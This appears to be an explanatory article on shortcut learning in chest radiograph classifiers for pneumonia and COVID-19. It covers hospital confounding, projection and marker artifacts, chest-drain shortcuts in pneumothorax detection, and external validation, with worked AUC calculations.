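# Shortcut learning in COVID-19 and pneumonia chest radiograph classifiers

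## Chest radiographs, classifiers and what counts as a shortcut

A chest radiograph classifier is a model that takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability for each of a set of labels, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Researchers have trained many of these models with deep neural networks, and several that scored well turned out to depend on something other than the lungs, such as the hospital an image came from, a metal letter at its edge, printed text, the patient's position, or the public collection that supplied the image. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It matters to patients because such a model can fail at the next hospital. It also bears on whether a model that detects disease by unknown means is using a sign that medicine has missed. At least one team presented the features of its COVID-19 classifier as possible new biomarkers (measurable features with confirmed significance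 for a disease).

### What a radiograph records

To make a chest radiograph, a technologist sends X-rays through the chest onto a detector. Air lets most of them through and appears dark, while bone, fluid and the heart absorb more and appear pale. In the standard view, the posteroanterior (PA) projection, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam travels from back to front. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Chest Radiography* recommends taking this view with the patient upright and at full inspiration, and with the X-ray source at least 72 inches (1.8 metres) from the detector. If a patient cannot stand, staff often wheel a portable machine to the bed, slide the detector behind the patient's back and send the beam from front to back, which gives an anteroposterior (AP) projection.

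The same chest looks different in the two views. The heart sits near the front of the chest, so in an AP image it is farther from the detector and casts a wider shadow; the shorter distance to the source and the shallow breath of a sick patient widen the shadow further, according to *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine*. The shoulder blades also lie over the upper lungs in an AP image (*Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease*). *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* (Khan, Al-Jahdali and colleagues, 2009) includes two radiographs of one patient taken minutes apart. In the first, taken after a poor breath, the bases of the lungs look clouded and the middle of the chest looks wide, while the second looks entirely normal.

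The College's companion document, the *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography*, lists candidates for portable imaging as patients who are critically ill or unstable, are on life support, or have a condition that prevents them from going to the imaging department. The reference site Radiopaedia adds infectious patients, a category relevant to COVID-19. The projection therefore carries information about how sick a patient is, apart from what the lungs show.

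Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, compared the labels of anteroposterior (AP) and posteroanterior (PA) images in 112,104 radiographs from a public collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 40% of them AP. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds that an image was labeled "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air) were 3.27 times as high in AP images as in PA images. For an enlarged heart, the ratio was only 1.19. Software extracted these labels from radiologists' reports, so they are imperfect. The study also cannot separate the effect of the view from the effect of the illness. Yayan says one would want both views of the same patients to do that.

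Chest radiographs also contain artifacts, which are features that come from how someone took, processed or collected the image and not from the patient's body. The American College of Radiology says each image should be permanently marked with the facility, the patient's name and number, the right or left side, the patient's position, and the date and time. The side marker, a metal or printed L or R, is called a laterality marker. Collections released for research leave out patients' names but often keep markers and other writing. Contrast and texture also vary, because exposure settings differ between fixed and portable machines, and the software that sharpens edges or suppresses noise generally differs by manufacturer. Cropping and file conversion can leave borders.

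### What pneumonia looks like, and why the image seldom settles it

In pneumonia, infection fills the small air sacs of the lung with fluid and cells, so a region that is normally dark on a radiograph looks pale. Radiologists call the pale patch an opacity. Where it is dense, airways that still hold air can show up against it as dark branches. In COVID-19 pneumonia, the opacities are typically hazy and in both lungs, often toward the outer and lower parts. Jakhotia, Dhok and colleagues (2023), in *Portable Chest Radiograph*, studied 562 bedside images of 289 critically ill patients who had already tested positive for the COVID-19 virus in a laboratory test. They found the images good enough to diagnose pneumonia, though less informative than CT.

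Opacities are radiographic signs, visible features that clinicians accept as evidence of disease, but each can indicate several diseases. Fluid from a failing heart, bleeding and some cancers can all make the lung look pale. Khan and colleagues write that in intensive care, shadowing of the air spaces may look identical across quite different illnesses. A seriously ill patient can also have a normal radiograph, so physicians also consider the patient's history, any fever and blood tests.

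A classifier has only the pixels. If the lungs leave the answer uncertain, any other cue that narrows it down will improve the score.

### How a classifier learns and how researchers test it

Most COVID-19 and pneumonia chest radiograph classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide small numerical filters across the image. The early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe the last two steps in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. The next-to-last layer holds a list of numbers called features (1,024 in DenseNet-121, a common choice for chest images). The prediction layer multiplies each feature by a weight and combines the results into an output, which a final function turns into a probability.

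Training sets the weights. The network processes labelled images, a loss function penalises wrong answers, and an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the penalty. For N images x with labels y, the procedure looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss:

θ* = argmin (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

There is nothing about lungs in this formula. Any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss will do.

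Developers usually split their images at random into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for measuring final performance. They often report that performance as the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an expected AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUC does not depend on where a hospital sets the threshold for calling a case positive.

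An internal test uses unseen images from the same sources as the training images. An external test uses images from sources that played no part in training, and a model can score much lower on it. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained a model on CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford, to detect a collapsed lung. Its AUC was 0.81 on CheXpert and 0.74 on the NIH collection. New equipment, a different mix of patients or different labelling habits could all produce such a drop, so the drop alone isn't enough to establish the cause.

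External tests remain uncommon. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in 173 of them (24.5%).

### Why a shortcut passes the internal test

Unlike overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training images and then does badly on new ones, shortcut learning does not show up on the internal test.

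The general idea comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who illustrate it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. But it had learned to use position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position.

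At least three rules classify the original pictures correctly: going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller. All three give the right answers on any internal test, however many pictures it contains, so distinguishing between them requires pictures for which they give different answers.

Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, gives a medical example. Suppose the diseased and normal cases in a training set come from two manufacturers' machines, whose images are easy to tell apart. A model could learn to recognize the manufacturer and classify the training set perfectly. Its accuracy would be 50% on test images where each manufacturer supplies half of the diseased cases and half of the normal ones. A random split of the original data would not reveal this, because the test portion has the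 same link between manufacturer and disease, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) observes, and so do the validation images that developers use to pick the best model.

A network can settle on the manufacturer even when the disease is also visible, mostly because the manufacturer is easier to learn. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), models also tend toward shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the irrelevant ones. On a radiograph, the signs of pneumonia are noisier than a metal letter.

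Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. This is slightly too narrow for medical images, because some unwanted cues remain predictive across hospitals. For example, a chest drain accompanies a treated collapsed lung in any hospital. A better working definition of a shortcut is a cue that a model uses to predict the label but that is not the sign of disease it was meant to detect, whether or not the model's score falls on external data.

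### Spurious correlations and confounders

A cue and a label are spuriously correlated when they are associated in the data for reasons other than the disease. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such a correlation a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it.

A spurious correlation can still be reliable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon accounts for both, so changing the tide would not light up the sky, but the association is stable and could be used for prediction. The link between bedside images and serious illness is similar and should hold in most hospitals. Other correlations exist only because of how someone assembled a dataset, for example by taking the sick patients from one collection and the healthy ones from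 another.

A confounder is a factor linked both to the look of the image and to how common the disease is. The standard example is the hospital. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 radiographs, with 300 pneumonia cases at the first and 50 at the second. A model that recognises only the hospital gives every image from the first the same high score and every image from the second the same low one. Of the 350 × 1,650 = 577,500 possible pairs of a positive and a negative case, the model ranks 285,000 correctly and 35,000 wrongly, and ties on the other 257,500. With ties counting half, its AUC is 0.72 across both hospitals but exactly 0.5 within either one.

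A three-hospital study of pneumonia classifiers found a real case of this kind. The hospital is the confounder, and the marker or image texture that identifies the hospital is the shortcut. Some machine learning papers blur this useful distinction by using "confounder" for the shortcut itself.

### A cue can be present without being used

A trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate spuriously with the labels, a point that *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, makes formally.

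The usual way to look inside a model is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the network's internal numbers, but the results can be hard to interpret. Glocker and colleagues took networks trained to detect disease on chest radiographs, froze them, and replaced the prediction layer with a new one trained to predict the patient's recorded race. The new layer reached AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the group. This is weak evidence that disease training taught the networks about race, because the same test gave 0.77 to 0.79 on a network trained only on everyday photographs and 0.67 to 0.75 on one with random weights. The information was in the images, and even a random transformation preserved much of it. The test also cannot show whether the original prediction layer used that information, because it replaced that layer.

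*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the hospital where a brain scan was taken could be identified just as well from an untrained model as from a trained one, and about as well from the raw image.

Whether a probe can read a cue from a model's layers doesn't reliably show whether the model uses that cue. In a vision model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could read the count from parts of the final layers that had no causal effect on the output, but could barely read it from parts of the middle layers that did affect the output. To show that a model uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the output changes, or test the model on images that show the cue without the disease or the disease without the cue.

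### Three explanations of an accurate model

If a classifier predicts a disease well and nobody knows how, it may be using a known radiographic sign, such as an opacity, perhaps a faint one. It may instead be using an artifact or another shortcut that accompanies the disease without being a sign of it, or a real sign of the disease that nobody has named. It may also use different cues in different images.

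A cue that radiologists do not recognise may still be medically relevant, so their not recognising it is not decisive evidence against it. Glocker and colleagues note that networks have predicted blood pressure and smoking status from photographs of the retina, and patients' reported pain from knee radiographs. In the stars and moons example, the experimenters knew in advance which rule they wanted the network to learn, but in medicine not all the relevant features are known. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that we may want a medical model to do better than people.

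A feature that people cannot see is not necessarily a real sign of disease, because networks also pick up invisible shortcuts, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes in its review of medical imaging. Geirhos and colleagues propose a rule adapted from animal psychology, that a model should not be credited with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result. The rule allows that a model may have found a new sign, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims this. That burden is heavy for chest radiographs because the hospital, the side marker and the projection must all be ruled out first.

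## Pneumonia classifiers tested across three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much of a pneumonia classifier's score can come from the hospital alone. They trained classifiers on radiographs from two American hospital systems, separately and together, and tested them on images from a third. To their knowledge, nobody had checked whether a deep learning model for radiographs still worked at hospitals outside its training data.

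### The images, the labels and the model

The team used 158,323 frontal chest radiographs. Of these, 112,120 came from the NIH's public collection, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. The label "pneumonia" appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

Some of this difference is probably due to differences between the hospitals' patients. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 on average, and most of its images were portable radiographs of unstable inpatients. Indiana's patients were all outpatients and were 50 on average. The NIH did not report its mix of inpatients and outpatients, but Zech and colleagues think it included many outpatients.

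The rest of the difference comes from labelling. In Indiana, curators read the radiologists' reports and assigned the labels by hand, while the NIH used software with handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, the team labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a program to label the rest. This program counted a report as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospitals used. On 122 test reports, it correctly identified 34 of 41 positives and wrongly flagged 7 of 81 negatives, according to the preprint of the same study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). A positive label therefore means that a report described something consistent with pneumonia, which is weaker than a diagnosis.

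The classifier was a DenseNet-121 pretrained to classify everyday photographs. Its design reproduced CheXNet, an earlier pneumonia model with published results on the NIH images. The team reduced every radiograph to 224 × 224 pixels and trained one version of the classifier on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into training (70%), tuning (10%) and test (20%) groups, with no patient in more than one group, and kept all the Indiana images for external testing.

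### Scores inside and outside the training hospitals

The table gives the AUC of each version on each set of test images.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did significantly worse at the other training hospital than at its own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the test there included only 39 positive images and could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance.

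The pooled model scored 0.931 on the combined test set and 0.815 in Indiana, a significant drop (P = 0.001). If the threshold is set low enough to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the model wrongly flags 29% of negative images in the combined test set and 77% in Indiana.

The pooled model's combined AUC was 0.931, but its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, about the same as for models trained at one hospital. Training on both hospitals had hardly improved the model's ability to distinguish patients with pneumonia from patients without it at the same hospital. The combined AUC is higher because it also counts pairs with one image from each hospital, and a model can rank most of those correctly by recognising the hospital.

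The pooled model had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, so pooling may well have helped there, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure. An AUC of 0.931 would lead a new hospital to expect far better performance than it would get.

### How well a rule does if it looks only at the hospital

After external review, Zech and colleagues added a rule that ignores the image's content and scores each radiograph by how common pneumonia was at its hospital. Every Mount Sinai image gets the same score, and every NIH image gets a lower one. This rule reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

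The figure is easy to check. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of pneumonia cases that get the higher score, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of negative images that get it. A random positive image beats a random negative one with probability TPR × (1 − FPR). The two tie if both get the high score or both get the low one, and a tie counts half. Adding these up gives

AUC = TPR(1 − FPR) + ½[TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR)] = (1 + TPR − FPR)/2

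The combined test set held 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At the overall prevalences, Mount Sinai contributes about 2,869 positives and 5,519 negatives, and the NIH about 265 positives and 21,797 negatives. The high score goes to every Mount Sinai image, so

TPR = 2,869 / 3,134 = 0.915

FPR = 5,519 / 27,316 = 0.202

AUC = (1 + 0.915 − 0.202)/2 = 0.857

The remaining difference from 0.861 is mostly because pneumonia was slightly more common in the Mount Sinai test images than in the hospital's images overall. The published accuracy figures imply a rate of about 35.8% in the test images, and using that rate raises the result to 0.860.

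The same numbers show where the pooled model's 0.931 came from. Of all the pairs of a positive and a negative image in the combined test set, about 18.5% lie within Mount Sinai, 6.7% lie within the NIH, and 74.8% have one image from each. The overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for these groups, weighted by size:

0.931 = 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.067 × 0.733 + 0.748 × A

Solving for A shows that the pooled model ranked about 98% of the mixed pairs correctly, about the same as the hospital-only rule. The model's whole advantage over that rule therefore came from pairs within a hospital, which the rule can only score as ties.

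This does not yet prove that the pooled model used the hospital to predict pneumonia. Most of the mixed pairs compared a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it, and these might be easy to tell apart from the lungs alone if the Mount Sinai patients were sicker. The single-hospital models provide a rough check, because they could not learn from their training data that pneumonia was more common at one hospital than another. The same calculation gives 79% for the NIH model and 89% for the Mount Sinai model, so many of the mixed pairs were easy without any knowledge of the two hospitals' prevalences. The rise to 98% with pooled training suggests that the pooled model used the hospital, but it was also trained on more images and more varied ones.

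### Changing the prevalence on purpose

To separate these explanations, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which they set the pneumonia prevalence at each hospital. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women, and only the division of cases between the hospitals varied. In the balanced group, each hospital had a prevalence of 5%. In the most skewed groups, one hospital had 990 cases (9.9%) and the other had 10 (0.1%).

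The team trained a new classifier on each group and tested it twice. The internal test used held-out images with the same skew as the training data, and the external test always used the same 3,807 Indiana images. The last column of the table shows the results of the formula above for the chosen prevalences.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC | AUC from the hospital alone (calculated) |
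|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |

When pneumonia prevalence was balanced between the hospitals, the internal and external (Indiana) scores were nearly equal (P = 0.88). As the difference in prevalence grew, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. Choosing among the five models by internal score would have selected the one trained on the group most skewed towards Mount Sinai, which had the worst score in Indiana.

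The experiment is much better evidence than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815. Indiana differs from the training hospitals in its patients, equipment and labels, and any of these differences could have lowered the score there. In the experiment, they stay the same from one row to the next.

The internal score rose from 0.739 to 0.849 when nearly all the pneumonia cases came from the NIH. It should have fallen if the high combined scores arose only because Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker. The rise was smaller than when nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, as one would expect if Mount Sinai's patients did look sicker and this partly offset the hospital cue.

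The fall in the Indiana scores is less certain than the rise in the internal scores. The 95% confidence intervals for Indiana overlap, at 0.552 to 0.730 for the model most skewed towards Mount Sinai and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one. The paper tests each model's internal score against its Indiana score, but doesn't test the Indiana scores against each other. A skewed group also takes nearly all its pneumonia cases from one hospital, and this lack of variety could itself lower the external score, though it would not explain why the internal score rose.

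### How the hospital shows in the image

A model can use the hospital system as a shortcut only if the image contains information about where it was taken. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

The network's last convolutional layer keeps a rough spatial layout of the image in a 7 × 7 grid of cells, which the network normally averages before making a prediction. To find out which parts of an image revealed its hospital, the team applied the prediction weights to each cell separately, which gave 49 predictions per image. In 100 NIH radiographs, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells each identified the NIH with at least 95% probability. The count ranged from 21 to 49 per image.

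The corners of the images contributed most to identifying the hospital. In individual images, the strongest signal often came from the metal laterality marker, which differs between hospitals. Covering the marker would not have solved the problem, since most other regions of the image also identified the hospital. The team suggests this is because hospitals take, process and compress their images differently.

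Each cell in these late-layer maps draws on a wide area of the image, so 35.7 cells are not 35.7 separate pieces of evidence. The maps also describe the network that identified hospitals, not the one that detected pneumonia. They show that the cue was available nearly everywhere, but the evidence that pneumonia classifiers used it comes from the engineered groups.

### Wards, emergency department and scanner

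The same problem arises when a hospital trains a model only on its own images. Among Mount Sinai's portable radiographs, 28,841 came from inpatient wards and 2,235 from the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which department an image came from, and it correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images.

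The researchers learned why the task was so easy only when they looked through the images afterwards. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with the greyscale inverted, so that air appeared white, and those images carried distinctive text giving the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. Opening a few files from each department would have revealed the difference, but nobody had needed to do so in a project with tens of thousands of images.

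In this case, the department cue was little help in predicting pneumonia. Because 93% of the portable images came from the wards, a rule based only on department would have an AUC of about 0.51. The danger is greater where departments differ more, and the team gives the example of a hospital that uses one scanner for intensive care and another for outpatients.

External testing would not reveal every such cue. A model that gave portable images a higher probability of pneumonia might also perform well at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues say such models may generalise but have little clinical use.

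### What the three-hospital study leaves open

The researchers could not tell which differences between the hospitals mattered most, because they had few details about the patients. Possible differences in labelling make this harder to settle. If Mount Sinai's program marks a faint, doubtful opacity as pneumonia and the NIH's software does not, the hospital helps to predict the label even for patients with identical lungs. A model trained on the pooled data would score higher if it learned how each hospital's images are labelled, even if it got no better at finding disease.

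The Indiana test set was also small. It had only 39 positive images, which gave the pooled model a confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, and a single outpatient collection cannot represent all outside hospitals. The classifiers had no access to the patient's history or symptoms. Shrinking the images may have removed fine detail in the lungs and made the models more dependent on other cues, though the team did not test this. The team also did not fix an analysis plan in advance, and planned the work on hospitals and departments after training the pneumonia models.

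### Adding a second hospital to the training data

Researchers often respond to poor external results by collecting data from more hospitals. Compton, Zhang and colleagues tested this approach in *When More is Less* (2023), using four public collections: one from the NIH, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and PadChest from a Spanish hospital. For each pair of collections, they trained DenseNet-121 models to predict nine labels, using one collection or both, and tested each model on both hospitals.

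The researchers used worst-group accuracy instead of the AUC. Each pair of hospitals gives four groups of images, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. A pooled AUC can hide a group that the model nearly always gets wrong. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding training images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy, even though the test included that hospital. When the researchers kept the total number of training images the same, the share rose to 51%.

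Their evidence that the hospital caused this comes from which groups of patients gained accuracy and which lost it. If hospital A has more disease than hospital B, guessing from the hospital is right for A's diseased patients and B's healthy ones, and wrong for A's healthy patients and B's diseased ones. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups where this guess is right and fell in the groups where it is wrong. If the classifiers had instead learned more about the disease, accuracy should not have fallen in any group.

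Pneumonia was among the labels for which adding data hurt performance most. The added data nearly always improved detection of an enlarged heart, although its prevalence also differed widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to judge, so a model has less need to use the hospital as a cue. However, their pneumonia models were already poor, with a median worst-group accuracy of 0.16. Accuracy, unlike AUC, also depends on the classification threshold.

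The obvious remedy is to discard healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the prevalences match, much as in the balanced group of the three-hospital study. Balancing improved on unbalanced pooling in 45 of the 47 cases, but only 33 of those 45 beat training on a single hospital. It also throws data away and removes only the overall link between hospital and disease, so a link can remain among images that look alike.

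### Recognising the source without markers or background

Later studies have removed more and more of the image, and networks can still identify its source. Compton and colleagues kept only a square from the centre of each radiograph, far from any side marker. With a square of 128 × 128 pixels, a network identified the correct one of four collections with an accuracy of 0.994. With 8 × 8 pixels, about a thousandth of the image, accuracy was still 0.730, compared with 0.25 for guessing. This method avoids the weakness of the 7 × 7 maps, because a network cannot use pixels that the researchers have removed.

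In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) kept only the heart and lungs in each image, whereas other researchers have covered the lungs and kept the rest. They used 100,000 images from each of the same four collections, all converted to one file format and size. A ResNet-50, another common convolutional network, identified which collection the images came from with an F1 score of 99.0% (F1 combines the share of a class that a model finds with the share of its guesses that are right). When the images showed only the outlines of the organs, the score was 88.6%.

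To see what the network relied on, the researchers shuffled the images. Cutting each image into patches and rearranging them only lowered the score for heart and lungs to 96.1%. Shuffling individual pixels, which destroys texture but keeps the same mixture of light and dark, lowered it to 57.8%. So texture carried much of the information, and brightness alone was enough to do far better than guessing. A developer could not remove either cue by covering part of the image with a black box.

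Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, removed another easy clue to an image's source, the share of bedside images in each collection, by using only posteroanterior images. Their DenseNet-161 correctly identified the source of 100.0% of test images from MIMIC-CXR and NIH, 99.9% from PadChest and 89.7% from CheXpert.

The source of an image also matters in foundation models, which are large networks trained once on large collections and then reused for many tasks. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared which radiographs 18 public foundation models treat as similar. On average, two models shared fewer than one of the ten radiographs that each placed closest to a given image. Their agreement depended more on the source collection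 and the view than on the findings.

Classifiers do not necessarily use these differences. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two public chest classifiers. Each computes 1,024 features per image, and the study used five of its outputs. Because each output is a weighted sum of the features, the researchers could calculate changes to the features that left all five outputs exactly the same. A monitor that tracked the features raised an alarm in all six tests of such changes, while one that tracked the outputs raised none. When the researchers altered the images themselves, for example by adding noise or blur, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the output monitor in 52%. Both classifiers fell short of the accuracy the researchers had required beforehand, so these percentages may not apply to better models, but features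 could still change without affecting the outputs.

### How much scores fall at other hospitals

The drop in performance on external data varies widely between studies. Rafferty and colleagues trained seven kinds of network on each of the four collections, tested every trained network on all four, and averaged the AUC over six labels. Their DenseNet-161 trained on NIH images had an average AUC of 0.921 on NIH, 0.723 on PadChest, 0.652 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.516, barely better than chance, on CheXpert.

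They conclude that the pair of collections matters more than the kind of network, but some of their results fit this poorly. A ResNet-50 and the deeper but otherwise similar ResNet-101, both trained on CheXpert, had almost the same internal AUC, 0.828 and 0.816. On PadChest, the ResNet-50 scored 0.590 and the ResNet-101 scored 0.880, higher than on CheXpert. The two networks may have learned different rules that worked about equally well on CheXpert, as shortcut learning would predict. Unstable training or a quirk in image preparation could also explain the difference, and we can't tell which from the AUCs alone.

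In other settings, performance hardly drops. In *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025) trained a DenseNet-121 on MIMIC-CXR, which consists largely of images of seriously ill inpatients. They then tested it on 259,361 radiographs of outpatients, 93% of them men, from the Boston station of the Veterans Health Administration. The AUC for pneumonia was 0.683 on these radiographs and 0.713 on held-out MIMIC-CXR images, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.338). Only two of the 14 labels had significantly lower scores: widened mediastinum, which fell from 0.727 to 0.519, and support devices such as tubes, which fell from 0.876 to 0.793.

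The small drop does not rule out shortcuts, because both hospitals are in Boston and a cue present at both would still work at the second. The external score also depends on the labels. Chandrashekar and colleagues used two programs to extract labels from the veterans' reports. The same model on the same images had an AUC for pneumonia of 0.683 with one program's labels and 0.755 with the other's. That difference is more than twice the drop between the hospitals.

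## Cues from patients and their treatment that hold across hospitals

Cues from the patient's body or treatment look much the same at every hospital. A model that relies on one can therefore keep most of its score on an external test, as can a model that relies on signs of a portable scanner. To find such a shortcut, researchers usually have to sort the test images by whether the cue is present.

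### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on a radiograph. They usually insert the drain after diagnosis, so a classifier that responds to it is detecting the treatment rather than the collapsed lung.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), the standard demonstration, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a public reproduction of CheXNet trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain, and then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, compared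 with 0.87 overall. A clustering program that grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's features, without any drain labels, produced a similar division, with drains in 84% of the images in its low-error cluster and 17% of those in its high-error cluster.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put the share of pneumothorax images with drains at 80%, which does not quite fit their AUCs of 0.94 for images with drains and 0.77 for those without. If both groups were compared with the same negatives, the overall AUC should be the average of the two weighted by group size, which is 0.91. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, list drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images (63%) in the NIH collection's official test set. That share gives 0.88, much nearer the published overall AUC. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not depend on which share is right.

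The gap matters because a pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually benign once treated. The model ranks the patients who would gain most from an alert least accurately, which can't be seen from its overall AUC of 0.87.

*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) used 4,758 radiographs from a public pneumothorax collection, half of them positive, and divided the positives into quarters by the size of the air pocket. A drain was present in 77% of the smallest quarter and 71% of the largest. These figures count against the idea that drained cases may be easier to see because doctors drain the largest pneumothoraces. Drains shrink the air pocket, so the figures are weak evidence of its size before treatment, but they show that the drained cases in such a collection are not the ones with the most visible air.

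Overall, 73.7% of the positives in this collection had a drain, and so did 11.2% of the negatives. The formula used earlier for a rule with two scores shows how far the drain alone would go:

AUC = (1 + 0.737 − 0.112)/2 = 0.81

Li and colleagues tested eight large pretrained models by freezing each one and training a new prediction layer on top. The AUCs ranged from 0.87 to 0.96. They then compared small pneumothoraces with and without a drain and concluded that the models were using drains as a shortcut.

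*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a classifier consistently predicted a higher probability of pneumothorax when a chest drain was present, both in images labelled positive and in those labelled negative. A larger air pocket could not explain the increase in the negative images, because those patients had no pneumothorax.

### The drain cue at a second hospital

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested their Stanford-trained models on sets of Stanford and NIH images, varying the share of positive images that showed drains. Each set had 300 positive images and the same number of negatives without drains. The table gives the average AUCs of models trained on 24,000 Stanford images.

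| Positive test images | Stanford | NIH | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 | 0.036 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 | 0.066 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 | 0.112 |

When the models were tested at a different hospital, their scores fell about three times as much on pneumothoraces without drains as on those with drains. What they had learned about drains transferred better than the rest. The averages come from only three training runs, and the NIH scores varied by about 0.03 between runs, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

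A developer might test the model at Stanford on an even mix and get 0.810. If every pneumothorax at the second hospital had a drain, the score there would be 0.811, and the model would seem to generalise perfectly. If the second hospital also had an even mix, the score would drop moderately, and the developer could easily blame the equipment or the labels.

### Why the gap looks smaller in MedCLIP

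Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest radiographs and medical text. They froze its image network, a ResNet-50, and trained simple prediction layers on the NIH images. The last of these layers had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This gap was 0.028, compared with the 0.17 found in 2019.

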